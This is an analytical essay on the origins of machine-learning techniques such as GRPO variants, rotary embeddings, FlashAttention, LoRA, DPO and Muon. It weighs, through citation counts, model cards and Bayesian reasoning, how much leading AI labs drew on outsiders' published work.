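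The other flaw comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. If 4 of 8 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one gets −1. If only 1 is correct, it gets +2.65 and the rest get −0.38. The average size of the advantages is then 66% of what it is with 4 correct answers. Without the division, it would be 44%.

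Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". When they compared the two versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers from GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, answer length levelled off and wrong answers were substantially shorter, while accuracy was about the same. Some of the growth in R1-Zero's answers, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning, may therefore have come from GRPO's formula. The experiment doesn't show how much harm the difficulty bias does, because it removed both divisions together.

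Other measurements suggest that the length bias is real but often small. *R²PO* (2026) reports that, on a sample of only 100 grade-school mathematics questions, 100 steps of GRPO lengthened a model's wrong answers by 5%, from an average of 281 tokens to 295, and left correct answers at 212. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated some of its experiments with the corrected formula and found the same trends in performance.

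The effect of GRPO's length averaging depends on the model. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that it made training unstable for a small pre-trained Qwen model, whose answers to the same question varied widely in length. Training was stable for a model that had already learned from R1's solutions, because its answers were more uniform in length.

The length bias didn't originate with GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO for language models and found the same division by length in all of them, although PPO's original formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pre-training, where it is harmless because every text has the same length. A leading lab with its own PPO code may have made the same mistake or corrected it years earlier.

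### DAPO, GSPO and later practice

DAPO, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, changes several parts of GRPO. It discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more questions to replace them, so that every group in a batch contributes to training. It gives every token in a batch the same weight, so that long wrong answers no longer receive a smaller penalty per token. It also raises the upper limit on the ratio ρ from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise faster, and softens the penalty for answers that exceed the length limit. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain GRPO reached 30% on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and DAPO reached 50%. Replacing the all-right and all-wrong groups produced the largest single gain.

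Alibaba's Qwen team published GSPO in July 2025 to fix a different problem. GRPO calculates the ratio ρ separately for each token, although the reward applies to the whole answer. In mixture-of-experts models, a small update can send a token to different sub-networks, which can change its probability sharply and make training unstable. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

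This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so a jump in one token's probability has little effect on it. If a single token in a 1,000-token answer becomes twice as likely and the rest stay the same, the mean rises by only 0.07%.

GRPO and its variants were still commonly used in 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, presents Dr. GRPO, DAPO and RLOO as a set of fixes. It recommends Dr. GRPO when a model's answers keep getting longer but not more accurate.

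### Adoption by open-weight developers

Several developers describe using GRPO in their technical reports. Alibaba used it for Qwen3, and Nvidia for its largest Llama-Nemotron reasoning model. Mistral's 2025 paper on its Magistral models describes a heavily modified version, with no KL penalty, no averaging within each answer and a higher upper limit on ρ. Ai2 made similar changes for Olmo 3 and also dropped the division by the standard deviation.

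A developer who makes all these changes keeps little of what was new in GRPO. Every version still compares each answer with other answers to the same question, a technique Mnih and Rezende published eight years before DeepSeek did. Developers who adopt "GRPO" are therefore partly adopting an older idea that DeepSeek made popular.

### What the leading labs have disclosed

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports only that the company trained these models with "similar CoT RL techniques as OpenAI o3". (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) The card doesn't name an algorithm, and OpenAI has not published o3's. It does name rotary embeddings, YaRN, grouped-query attention and FlashAttention, and cites the papers behind them. OpenAI was therefore willing to credit outsiders for the architecture and even for FlashAttention, which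 nobody could detect in the weights. It probably chose to keep its reinforcement learning method private, and it would have had reason to do so whether the method was GRPO or something better.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made the company's best-known statement about DeepSeek's methods in a January 2025 post on X. He congratulated DeepSeek on R1 and wrote that its paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. Chen was in a position to know, since OpenAI lists him among the leaders of the o1 project.

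Chen's remark was about the R1 paper as a whole, and he didn't mention GRPO or say which ideas he meant. He most likely meant the general approach of rewarding a model for correct answers and letting it learn how to reason on its own, which can be done with PPO, RLOO or GRPO. He had an interest in presenting OpenAI as having been first, but OpenAI did release o1 four months before DeepSeek released R1, which supports him on the general approach.

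OpenAI's work on reasoning also began before DeepSeek published GRPO. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that a project called RLSlow produced its first convincing results in mid-2023. These gave the team confidence that it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. Pachocki was writing from memory three years later and doesn't identify the algorithm. If the date is right, OpenAI had a working method for the same purpose at least half a year before DeepSeekMath came out. It could still have switched to GRPO later to save memory.

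No public document shows Google or Anthropic using GRPO for a flagship model, and neither company has named the algorithm it uses for reasoning. Google's researchers published the group baseline in 2016, but this doesn't show the company was using it for language models in 2024.

It is therefore unknown whether any of the three leading labs adopted GRPO. OpenAI very likely had a comparable reinforcement learning method, one that could train models to reason, before February 2024, and Google had published GRPO's central idea. There is too little evidence to tell what Anthropic had. The documented adopters are all outside the leading group, as with multi-head latent attention.

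## How many techniques in documented models came from outside the leading labs

Measuring how often leading labs use outsiders' techniques requires a full list of the techniques in a model and the origin of each, which six well-known cases can't provide. Such lists exist only for models that their developers have described in detail, and most of those developers are not leading labs.

### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

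Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training techniques from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett went through the papers on these models and their predecessors, and kept the techniques that the developers had used or had cited as inspiration. The catalogue gives the sector and country behind each technique but not the authors' employers, so this grouping by employer is a new count and not Barnett's own:

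| Origin | Techniques | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Google, DeepMind or OpenAI | 8 | Transformer, grouped-query attention |
| Universities | 7 | FlashAttention, the AdamW optimizer |
| Meta | 5 | Raising RoPE's base for longer texts |
| DeepSeek | 5 | Multi-head latent attention |
| Microsoft | 3 | ZeRO, which divides training data structures among chips |
| Nvidia | 3 | Splitting large matrices among chips |
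| Other companies | 5 | Rotary position embeddings |

The leading labs published 8 of the 36 techniques, or 22%. LLM.int8(), a method for calculating with 8-bit numbers, is listed under other companies but could arguably go under Meta.

Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, and some of DeepSeek's five entries build directly on other people's ideas. For example, DeepSeek's test of fill-in-the-middle training came two years after OpenAI published the technique, and its version of multi-token prediction came eight months after Meta published that one. Without the ten entries from Meta and DeepSeek, the leading labs' share rises to 8 of 26, or 31%, and universities' share rises to 27%.

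The leading labs' contributions are also older than the rest. All eight were public by May 2023, and none of the 12 most recent entries comes from a leading lab. The sample is small, since eight of those 12 are Meta's or DeepSeek's own techniques, but the pattern is consistent with the leading labs' growing secrecy.

The count is good evidence of where open developers found their techniques, but that secrecy makes it much weaker evidence of what the leading labs took from outside. Meta and DeepSeek could use only their own ideas and those that others had made public, so a technique that OpenAI kept to itself can't be on the list, however important it is. The count also gives the transformer the same weight as a minor improvement in scheduling work across chips. It covers only pre-training, so it leaves out LoRA, DPO, GRPO and OpenAI's work on RLHF.

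### How much computing power the techniques took

Outsiders could contribute so much partly because many of the original experiments used little computation. Barnett estimated the computation behind each technique by adding up the training runs in the paper that introduced it. Nine of the 36 techniques needed almost none. Most of these were faster ways to compute mathematically the same result, which a developer can check without training a whole model.

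The median for the other 27 was about $2.8\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, which eight H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could do in ten days. The experiments in the original RoPE paper would take the same chips about 8 hours, and those for multi-head latent attention about a year and a half. Six of the seven university techniques needed less than $10^{21}$ FLOPs, which would take these chips under four days.

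Barnett also estimated that limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the techniques, as would limiting them to the total computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The hardware estimate is less certain because figures are available for only 23 of the techniques, 13 or 14 of which fit within eight H100s. Ten of the 13 techniques without hardware figures used more than $10^{22}$ FLOPs, so the true share that fits within eight H100s may be lower.

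These totals leave out failed experiments and later tests by other people. For example, the figure for RoPE doesn't include EleutherAI's comparisons, which gave larger developers a better reason to adopt it than the original paper did. A small group may therefore invent a technique but need someone with more chips to show that it works at scale.

The experiments are also getting bigger. Among techniques that needed substantial computation, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, Barnett expects the median for these techniques to reach $10^{24}$ FLOPs by 2028, which would take 1,000 H100s about a month. Few university groups could afford that. But researchers used more computation partly because they had more, so the trend may overstate how much they will need.

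### The largest documented models in 2023

An older count gives Google a much larger role. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, examined the ten largest language models with public documentation as of June 2023, including Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's LLaMA. They took a list of techniques from a survey of the field and traced each to the earliest paper they could find. Then they checked which of the ten models used it, counting each use as one adoption. The final list had 26 techniques:

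| Company | Techniques published | Adoptions in the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 |

Each company's techniques averaged about four adoptions apiece, so Google led because it had published more of them. Four of the ten models also came from Google or DeepMind, whose researchers would naturally have used Google's ideas.

This count doesn't measure how much universities contributed. Cottier and colleagues wanted to compare companies, so they left out techniques whose authors were all academics, such as the Adam optimizer. They kept any technique with at least one author at a company. For example, they credit Google with layer normalization, although two of its three authors worked only at the University of Toronto.

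GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are missing because OpenAI and Google had published too little about them. As a result, none of the ten models came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The 19 adoptions listed for OpenAI are cases of other companies using its ideas, and there is no figure for how often OpenAI used ideas from other companies.

Small decisions about what counts as a technique also affect the ranking. OpenAI gets credit for prompting, the discovery that a model can learn a task from examples in its input. Without that entry, Meta would overtake OpenAI. Cottier and colleagues excluded weight decay, a common way to keep parameters small, because its origins go back at least to statistical work from 1943. They describe their choices as somewhat arbitrary and advise particular caution with these results.

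They also compared the companies' largest training runs. Meta's were always much smaller than the largest at the time. The gap was narrowest in May 2022, when it was about sixfold. This supports treating Meta as an outsider when counting where techniques came from.

### The parts of OpenAI's gpt-oss

A leading lab's own model is a better test. OpenAI's August 2025 model card for gpt-oss describes most of the architecture and cites a source for nearly every part. One source is a post on Evan Miller's personal blog about a flaw in attention.

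The flaw comes from softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that the unneeded attention usually goes to the first few tokens, whatever they are, and called these tokens attention sinks.

Researchers from MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and Nvidia found that models failed when they tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent part of a long text in the KV cache. With only the latest 1,024 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158, so its predictions were useless. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

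Miller's remedy, off-by-one attention, adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

$$\frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score for token i. Suppose a head gives three tokens a score of −3 each. Ordinary softmax gives each token a weight of one-third, because its weights depend only on the differences between scores. With the extra 1, each weight is about 0.04, so the three tokens contribute little to the head's output. If one token scored 5 instead, its weight would still be about 0.99.

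Xiao and colleagues compared Miller's off-by-one attention with their own remedy, a special token at the start of every training text that the model can learn to use as a sink. In models with 160 million parameters, off-by-one attention reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When the cache kept one initial token and the latest 1,023, perplexity was 19.9 with off-by-one attention and 18.0 with the learned token. With four initial tokens, both methods had a perplexity of 18.0, the same as an ordinary model, so neither improved prediction in general.

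OpenAI combined the two ideas by giving each head a learned number in the denominator in place of Miller's fixed 1. This probably helps most in the half of gpt-oss's layers that attend only to the latest 128 tokens. The first tokens of the text soon fall outside that window, so these layers can't use them as a sink.

The full list of parts, with the employers of the people who wrote the cited works, is as follows:

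| Component | Work that OpenAI cites | Authors' employers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 | Google |
| Mixture of experts | Shazeer and colleagues, 2017, and two later papers | Google |
| SwiGLU activation function | Shazeer, 2020 | Google |
| Grouped-query attention | Ainslie and colleagues, 2023; Shazeer, 2019 | Google |
| Alternating local and full attention | Child and colleagues, 2019; the GPT-3 paper | OpenAI |
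| Normalization before each block | Xiong and colleagues, 2020; the GPT-2 paper | Microsoft and Chinese institutes; OpenAI |
| RMSNorm | Zhang and Sennrich, 2019 | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich |
| Rotary position embeddings | Su and colleagues | Zhuiyi Technology |
| YaRN | Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Nous Research, EleutherAI, University of Geneva |
| Learned number in softmax | Miller, 2023; Xiao and colleagues | Personal blog; MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon, Nvidia |
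| FlashAttention | Dao and colleagues, 2022 | Stanford, University at Buffalo |
| 4-bit number format | Open Compute Project, 2023 | Industry consortium |
| PyTorch | Paszke and colleagues, 2019 | Mainly Facebook |
| Triton | Tillet and colleagues, 2019 | Mainly Harvard |

Of the ten architecture components in the first ten rows, Google or OpenAI published five, outsiders published four, and one has sources of both kinds. The last four rows are software and number formats, all from outside the leading labs. By this count, outsiders supplied 8 of the 14 parts, but the transformer and the mixture of experts, which shape the model most, came from Google.

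RMSNorm is the simplest of the techniques that came from outside the leading labs. It divides each entry in a vector by the root mean square of all the entries, which keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through the model's layers. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, so it becomes about (0.85, 1.13). Layer normalization, the older method, also subtracts the mean, which takes more computation. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the RMSNorm paper would take about 12 hours on eight H100s. Meta, OpenAI and Google have since used RMSNorm.

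Outside ideas can also reach a lab when their creators join it. Philippe Tillet created Triton at Harvard and kept developing it after joining OpenAI, so by 2025 it was as much OpenAI's software as an outsider's. He is listed as a contributor to gpt-oss.

### Google's Gemma models

Google's open-weight models use many of the same outside techniques. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists RMSNorm, RoPE and grouped-query attention. The developers extended the context window from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 with a method similar to Meta's position interpolation, whereas OpenAI used YaRN. Google also used a version of Microsoft's ZeRO to spread the optimizer's data among chips.

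Gemma 3's reinforcement learning relied on improved versions of BOND, WARM and WARP, three methods from Google's own researchers. But Google DeepMind cites outside work, DeepSeek's R1 and a project from Ai2, for the idea of rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The citations don't show that Google learned the idea from either source, since OpenAI's o1 had already come out.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that keeps RMSNorm and RoPE, but its global attention layers use a modified RoPE that rotates only a quarter of each key. The report credits this change to a 2025 paper, and at least three of that paper's five authors also contributed to Gemma 4. Google was therefore improving a method it had earlier adopted from outside.

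Most of the Gemma 4 models also save memory by using the same vector as key and value in these layers. Three-quarters of the vector is the same in both roles. The other quarter is stored twice, rotated for the key and unrotated for the value. The cache therefore holds 1.25 vectors per token instead of 2, which would explain the 37.5% saving that Google DeepMind reports.

For this technique, Google cites Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026), *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, from BrainChip, a small chip company. In a 300-million-parameter model, they found that reusing keys as values halved the cache and raised perplexity by only 3.1%. The paper appeared in June 2026, two months after Google released the first Gemma 4 models, so the citation doesn't establish that Google borrowed the idea from outside. Google's team may have known an earlier version, since Kayyam and colleagues trace the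 idea to a 2023 paper by Kayyam. Google's team may also have thought of it themselves and added the citation when they wrote the report.

Other components can also count as a leading lab's or an outsider's, depending on which citation one follows. OpenAI cites Google's 2017 paper for mixture of experts, while Google cites academic work from 1991. For attention limited to nearby tokens, OpenAI cites its own 2019 work, while the Gemma 3 report cites a 2020 paper from Ai2. Google also changed its own attribution for QK-norm, which rescales queries and keys to keep attention scores from growing too large. The Gemma 3 report names three works from 2023 and 2024 as inspiration, but the Gemma 4 report cites a single paper from 2020.

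### Whether open models resemble the flagships

The main objection to using gpt-oss and Gemma as evidence is that a lab might keep its best designs out of an open model and build it from published techniques instead. If labs do this, their flagship models rely less on outside techniques than their open models do.

The gpt-oss card leaves out the reinforcement learning algorithm, the optimizer and almost all detail about the training data, which gives the objection some support. OpenAI was clearly protecting some of its methods, and it may have protected parts of its architecture by not using them in gpt-oss.

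But some evidence suggests that the open models resemble the flagships. Google DeepMind says it designed Gemma 3 together with the Gemini models, and Gemma 3 shares a tokenizer with Gemini 2.0. On several reasoning and coding tests, the larger gpt-oss model came close to o4-mini, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. This shows that public architectural parts were good enough for a strong model, though much of its ability may have come from OpenAI's undisclosed training methods. OpenAI also says its version of SwiGLU is unconventional in that it limits large values and adds a connection around part of the calculation. A team working purely from published designs would have had little reason to make these changes, so they may come from OpenAI's internal models.

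It would also be expensive to build and test a separate architecture just to hide the usual one. Labs most likely start from designs their engineers already know and remove whatever they consider most valuable. If so, the flagships probably use RMSNorm and RoPE too, or did until something better replaced them, but outside techniques probably make up a larger share of gpt-oss than of GPT-5.

### Muon, a recent case

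The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters, is one of the parts that OpenAI didn't describe, and outsiders have recently made progress on it. For years, nearly all developers of large models used Adam or its variant AdamW. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, published an alternative as open code, with a post on Keller Jordan's personal website. They estimated that it used training data over 30% more efficiently while adding less than 3% to the running time.

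AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon treats each large matrix of parameters as a whole. Muon keeps a running average of the matrix's gradients, which may be large in a few directions and tiny in others. This average, G, can be written as $U\Sigma V^T$, where U and V describe directions and Σ contains the size of the change in each. Muon sets all the sizes to roughly 1, which leaves $UV^T$. If the gradient were 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, ordinary gradient descent would change the model 100 times as much in the first direction. Muon would change it about equally in both, so the model also learns from weaker signals.

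Muon owes much of this to Shampoo, an optimizer that Google researchers published in 2018, and Jordan and colleagues point out the connection. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices that it builds up from earlier gradients. If it used only the current gradient, the result would be

$$(GG^T)^{-1/4}\,G\,(G^TG)^{-1/4}=U\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,V^T=UV^T$$

which is what Muon aims for. Shampoo has to compute the fourth roots of large matrices, which is slow. Muon gets an approximate answer with a few matrix multiplications, which chips do very quickly. It also needs less memory than AdamW, because it keeps one running average for each parameter instead of two.

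The first tests of Muon used a 124-million-parameter model, in a public contest to train it as fast as possible. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, then tried Muon on a larger scale. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) reports that Muon needed about 52% as much computation as AdamW to reach the same performance. Moonshot released a 16-billion-parameter model trained with Muon. According to PyTorch, Moonshot later used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, and Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5.

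A later comparison also favoured Muon, though less strongly. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested both optimizers on models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. Muon consistently matched or beat AdamW, and it kept improving when each training step processed more text, while AdamW did not. Larger steps help large labs divide the work among more chips. However, AdamW worked better for one kind of layer.

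Muon went from a personal website to some of the largest open-weight models in about a year, but it is harder to tell whether the leading labs use it. The gpt-oss card and the Gemma 4 report don't name an optimizer, and it can't be inferred from the released weights. Google is the least likely of the three leading labs to have lacked the underlying idea, because its researchers published Shampoo six years before Muon. If Google has since switched to Muon, it probably gained a faster version of a method it already knew.

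## Whether adoption shows that a leading lab lacked the idea

In all six cases, researchers at a leading lab had already developed something similar to the outsider's technique or were doing so at the same time. A leading lab's use of the technique therefore doesn't by itself show that the lab learned the idea from the outsider.

| Technique, publisher and date | Leaders' earlier documented method | Nearest equivalent in a leading lab | First documented use | Delay | Finding |
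|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings (Zhuiyi, March 2021) | Learned positions (OpenAI), relative positions (Google) | T5's relative bias, Google, 2019 | Google's PaLM, April 2022 | 13 months | Google replaced a near-equivalent |
| LoRA (Microsoft, June 2021) | Full fine-tuning | Adapter layers, Google, 2019 | Microsoft, on OpenAI's GPT-3, 2021 | Same year | OpenAI may have lacked the idea |
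| FlashAttention (Stanford and Buffalo, May 2022) | Sparse-attention kernels (OpenAI) | Chunked attention, Google, December 2021 | OpenAI's Triton code, by July 2023 | Up to 14 months | OpenAI probably learned it from outside |
| DPO (Stanford, May 2023) | PPO with a reward model (OpenAI) | SLiC-HF, Google, May 2023 | OpenAI's fine-tuning service, December 2024 | 19 months | OpenAI adopted it as a product |
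| GRPO (DeepSeek, February 2024) | PPO (OpenAI) | Group baseline, Google DeepMind, 2016 | None | – | Adoption unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention (DeepSeek, May 2024) | Multi-query attention (Google) | Grouped-query attention, Google, 2023 | None | – | Adoption unknown |

The nearest equivalent came from Google in every case, which may partly reflect how much Google published. Anthropic is not in the table because it has not disclosed its use of these techniques or what it had before them.

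The delays also depend on when labs disclose their techniques, since each delay is measured from an outsider's publication to the first document that shows the technique in use. OpenAI's first documented use of rotary embeddings in a model, gpt-oss, came 53 months after Su's post, but the company may have switched to them years earlier.

LoRA has the shortest delay because Microsoft, which published it, was also its first user. Microsoft's profile of Yu Hu, who led the work, describes a 2021 feature of Power Apps, a tool for building business software, as the company's first product feature powered by GPT-3. Microsoft had fine-tuned GPT-3 with LoRA. This is documented use of LoRA on an OpenAI model, but by OpenAI's partner rather than OpenAI itself.

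### What a citation or a switch implies

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let L be the possibility that a lab lacked an idea before an outsider published it, and E the evidence:

$$P(L\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid L)\,P(L)}{P(E\mid L)\,P(L)+P(E\mid \text{not }L)\,P(\text{not }L)}$$

The probabilities that follow are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose that L starts at 50%, and that the lab later cites the outsider's paper in a model card. A lab that learned the idea from the paper might cite it 60% of the time. A lab that already used the idea privately might still cite it 50% of the time, because readers need a public reference. The citation then raises the probability only slightly:

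$$\frac{0.6\times0.5}{0.6\times0.5+0.5\times0.5}\approx55\%$$

Labs sometimes cite papers that they can't have learned from in their published form, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma 4's reuse of keys as values.

A visible switch is much better evidence. Suppose that the lab was still describing a worse method when the outsider's paper came out, and later documented the new one. This might happen 60% of the time if the lab lacked the idea, but only 10% of the time if it already had it, because few labs would keep building models with a method they knew to be worse. The probability then rises to 86%:

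$$\frac{0.6\times0.5}{0.6\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}\approx86\%$$

The result depends on what "lacked the idea" means. The 10% is reasonable for a lab that had already tested the technique and preferred it. If a single researcher had merely thought of it, the lab would probably have kept using the old method. Raising the 10% to 40% to allow for this brings the result down to 60%. A switch is therefore good evidence that a lab wasn't ready to use a technique, but weaker evidence that nobody there had thought of it.

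Google's adoption of rotary embeddings (RoPE) in PaLM is the clearest switch among the six cases. Google's GLaM and LaMDA papers had described relative positions only a few months earlier, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* lists DeepMind's Gopher as also using relative positions. Li (2026) writes in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that the PaLM paper gave performance on long sequences as one reason for choosing RoPE. But the old method was only slightly worse, so a team that already knew about rotation might not have hurried to change. Using 20% instead of 10% for the probability of such a delay gives a 75% probability that Google lacked the idea.

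For multi-head latent attention (MLA), there is no switch to assess. A lab would probably say nothing about its flagship's attention layers whether it had copied MLA from DeepSeek or invented something similar in 2023. If silence is equally likely in both cases, the probability that the lab lacked the idea stays at 50%. Li similarly lists GPT-4's position encoding as unpublished and warns against guessing it from earlier models.

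Google's open models add a little evidence. *Gemma* (2024) appeared two months before DeepSeek published MLA. The smaller Gemma model used multi-query attention, but the 7-billion-parameter model used full multi-head attention, with 28 layers and 16 heads of 256 entries. At two bytes per number, its cache takes 448 KiB per token, more than the 320 KiB of a Llama model with ten times as many parameters. This suggests that Google either had no good way to compress the cache without hurting quality or kept its method out of a model anyone could inspect. The short context of 8,192 tokens also made the large cache easier to tolerate. A year later, Google DeepMind used grouped-query attention rather than MLA in Gemma 3.

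### Ideas that leave no trace

Collecting examples of adoption gives a biased picture of what a lab knew. Suppose outsiders publish 40 useful ideas and a lab already has 30 of them (again, the numbers are invented). When outsiders publish those 30, nothing changes at the lab, so there is usually nothing to observe. The lab adopts the other 10. Someone who looks only at these adoptions will find that the lab learned something every time, and may conclude that outsiders usually know things the lab doesn't, even though this was true of only 10 of the 40 ideas.

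If the lab lacks only a quarter of the useful ideas that outsiders publish, the Bayes' rule calculation should start with a 25% probability that the lab lacked the idea, instead of 50%. With the earlier figures, a citation then raises that probability to 29%, and a visible switch raises it to 67%.

Secrecy causes the opposite error by hiding real cases of adoption. If the lab documents only 4 of the 10 ideas it adopted, an observer will miss the other 6. A second lab might have had none of the 40 ideas, adopted all of them and documented 4. The two labs would look the same from outside, although the second learned four times as much. A list of documented adoptions can therefore show that a lab learned some things from outsiders, but not what share of outsiders' ideas it already had.

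Choosing six famous techniques adds another bias, because each became famous by succeeding and most published methods don't succeed. In the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), Michael Crawshaw, a researcher joining the institute, describes the attempts to replace the Adam optimizer as a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". A lab's researchers may have read about dozens of these methods without knowing which, if any, was worth trying on a large model.

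### Ideas, tests and working products

A lab that has an idea may not have tested it at scale, or may have tested it without using it in its products. An outsider's paper can help at any of these stages. For example, Google DeepMind researchers published the group baseline later used in GRPO in 2016, but it was DeepSeek that showed, eight years later, how well it could work for training language models to reason.

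Testing is expensive even for the richest labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most of AI developers' compute spending goes to experiments. It also suggests that leading labs may prefer proven methods because failure costs more in a larger training run. An outsider's successful test can therefore be valuable to a lab that already had the idea among many others. EleutherAI provided such a test for rotary embeddings with GPT-J, ten months before Google described PaLM.

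Even a clear paper may leave much of this work to others. The Stanford team published DPO in May 2023, but Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that people took until about autumn to find the right data and settings. Developers who adopted it later, including OpenAI in its service for customers, could benefit from months of public trial and error as well as the original derivation.

Just knowing that something works can also save time. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with limited information. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. In these examples, others followed a leading lab, but a leading lab can follow an outsider in the same way. A lab with an untested idea for compressing the KV cache would have had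 more reason to pursue it after DeepSeek-V2 came out.

With FlashAttention, OpenAI used the published algorithm but wrote its own code. Triton's tutorial *Fused Attention* credits OpenAI's kernel team with an implementation of FlashAttention-2. It also credits the original Stanford paper and the earlier one by Rabe and Staats at Google. OpenAI's engineers therefore knew about both, but they implemented Dao's version, which was designed for speed on the Nvidia chips OpenAI used. In July 2023, Dao reported that FlashAttention was widely used to train and run large models.

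Outsiders can add a lot to a principle that a leading lab has already published, as Muon did to the principle behind Google's Shampoo. Muon came from a public contest based on nanoGPT, a small training program by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy. According to the Simons Foundation, Muon and other improvements cut the record time for training the model from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.23 minutes.

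Mathematicians at the Flatiron Institute and New York University made one of those improvements. Muon approximates its updates with polynomials, and its inventors had used the same coefficients in every round of the approximation. The mathematicians worked out the best coefficients for each round and called the result Polar Express. Noah Amsel, one of the team, says that some "frontier-scale" models now use it, but doesn't name them. The foundation that runs the institute has an interest in presenting its work as important, but anyone can use the contest to check the speed.

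### Researchers who joined a leading lab

Labs can also acquire techniques by hiring the people who invented them. If a technique then appears in the lab's models, it is hard to tell whether the lab learned it from the paper or from the inventor.

Google adopted rotary embeddings without hiring Su Jianlin, who developed them. Tech Buzz China's *SU Jianlin (苏剑林)* (2026) reports that Su worked at Zhuiyi from 2019 to 2023, so he was still there when Google described PaLM. Google must have learned about his method through publications, public code or other people. After leaving Zhuiyi, Su joined Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. In March 2026, Amazing Shenzhen (2026) named him as a joint first author of a new paper on Kimi's architecture. After FlashAttention, Tri Dao joined the start-up Together AI rather than a leading lab.

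Edward Hu, the first author of the LoRA paper, went to OpenAI, which his profile on the code-sharing website GitHub listed as his employer in 2024. OpenAI also had a connection to LoRA through its partner Microsoft, where Weizhu Chen's team published the method. Chen's Microsoft profile says he leads a group that works on training both companies' models. If OpenAI uses LoRA internally, it could have learned the method from the paper, from Hu or from Microsoft.

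Keller Jordan, one of Muon's creators, now works at OpenAI, according to the Simons Foundation. Since OpenAI hired Jordan, it has probably tested Muon, but no public document shows whether it uses the method.

A new employee can also help a lab use other people's ideas. Triton's creator, Philippe Tillet, joined OpenAI in 2020, according to NVIDIA's *Philippe Tillet*. OpenAI therefore had an expert in this kind of GPU programming when the Stanford team published FlashAttention two years later, and Dao used Tillet's improvements in the next version.

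These moves make it harder to tell how much leading labs owe to outsiders. If Jordan improves Muon at OpenAI, the improvement will count as the lab's own work, and the public may never hear of it. Publishing also makes such moves more likely, since recruiters can find good researchers through a public contest or a well-known paper.

Researchers also move in the other direction. John Schulman, for example, worked at OpenAI before Thinking Machines. But the leading labs tend to pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

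### Whether the labs would have found the techniques anyway

The best evidence that a lab would soon have found a technique is that someone else found a very similar one at about the same time. This happened with DPO, since Google published SLiC-HF in the same month. Deriving DPO also took little computing power. *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, praises the work for this reason. Anyone who knew the formula for the optimal model, at a leading lab or elsewhere, could have found the next step.

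The same applies to GRPO. Cohere applied a baseline nearly identical to GRPO's to language models in the same month that DeepSeek published the method, and OpenAI's reasoning project had produced convincing results in 2023. Without DPO or GRPO, leading labs would almost certainly still have had simple ways to train models on preferences and to train them to reason.

A leading lab probably wouldn't have taken long to develop FlashAttention either, since its main parts were already public and OpenAI had Tillet. But the running softmax had been public for four years before anyone published a fast method for long texts, so the availability of the parts didn't guarantee that someone would combine them quickly. A year or two seems a reasonable guess for how long a lab would have taken.

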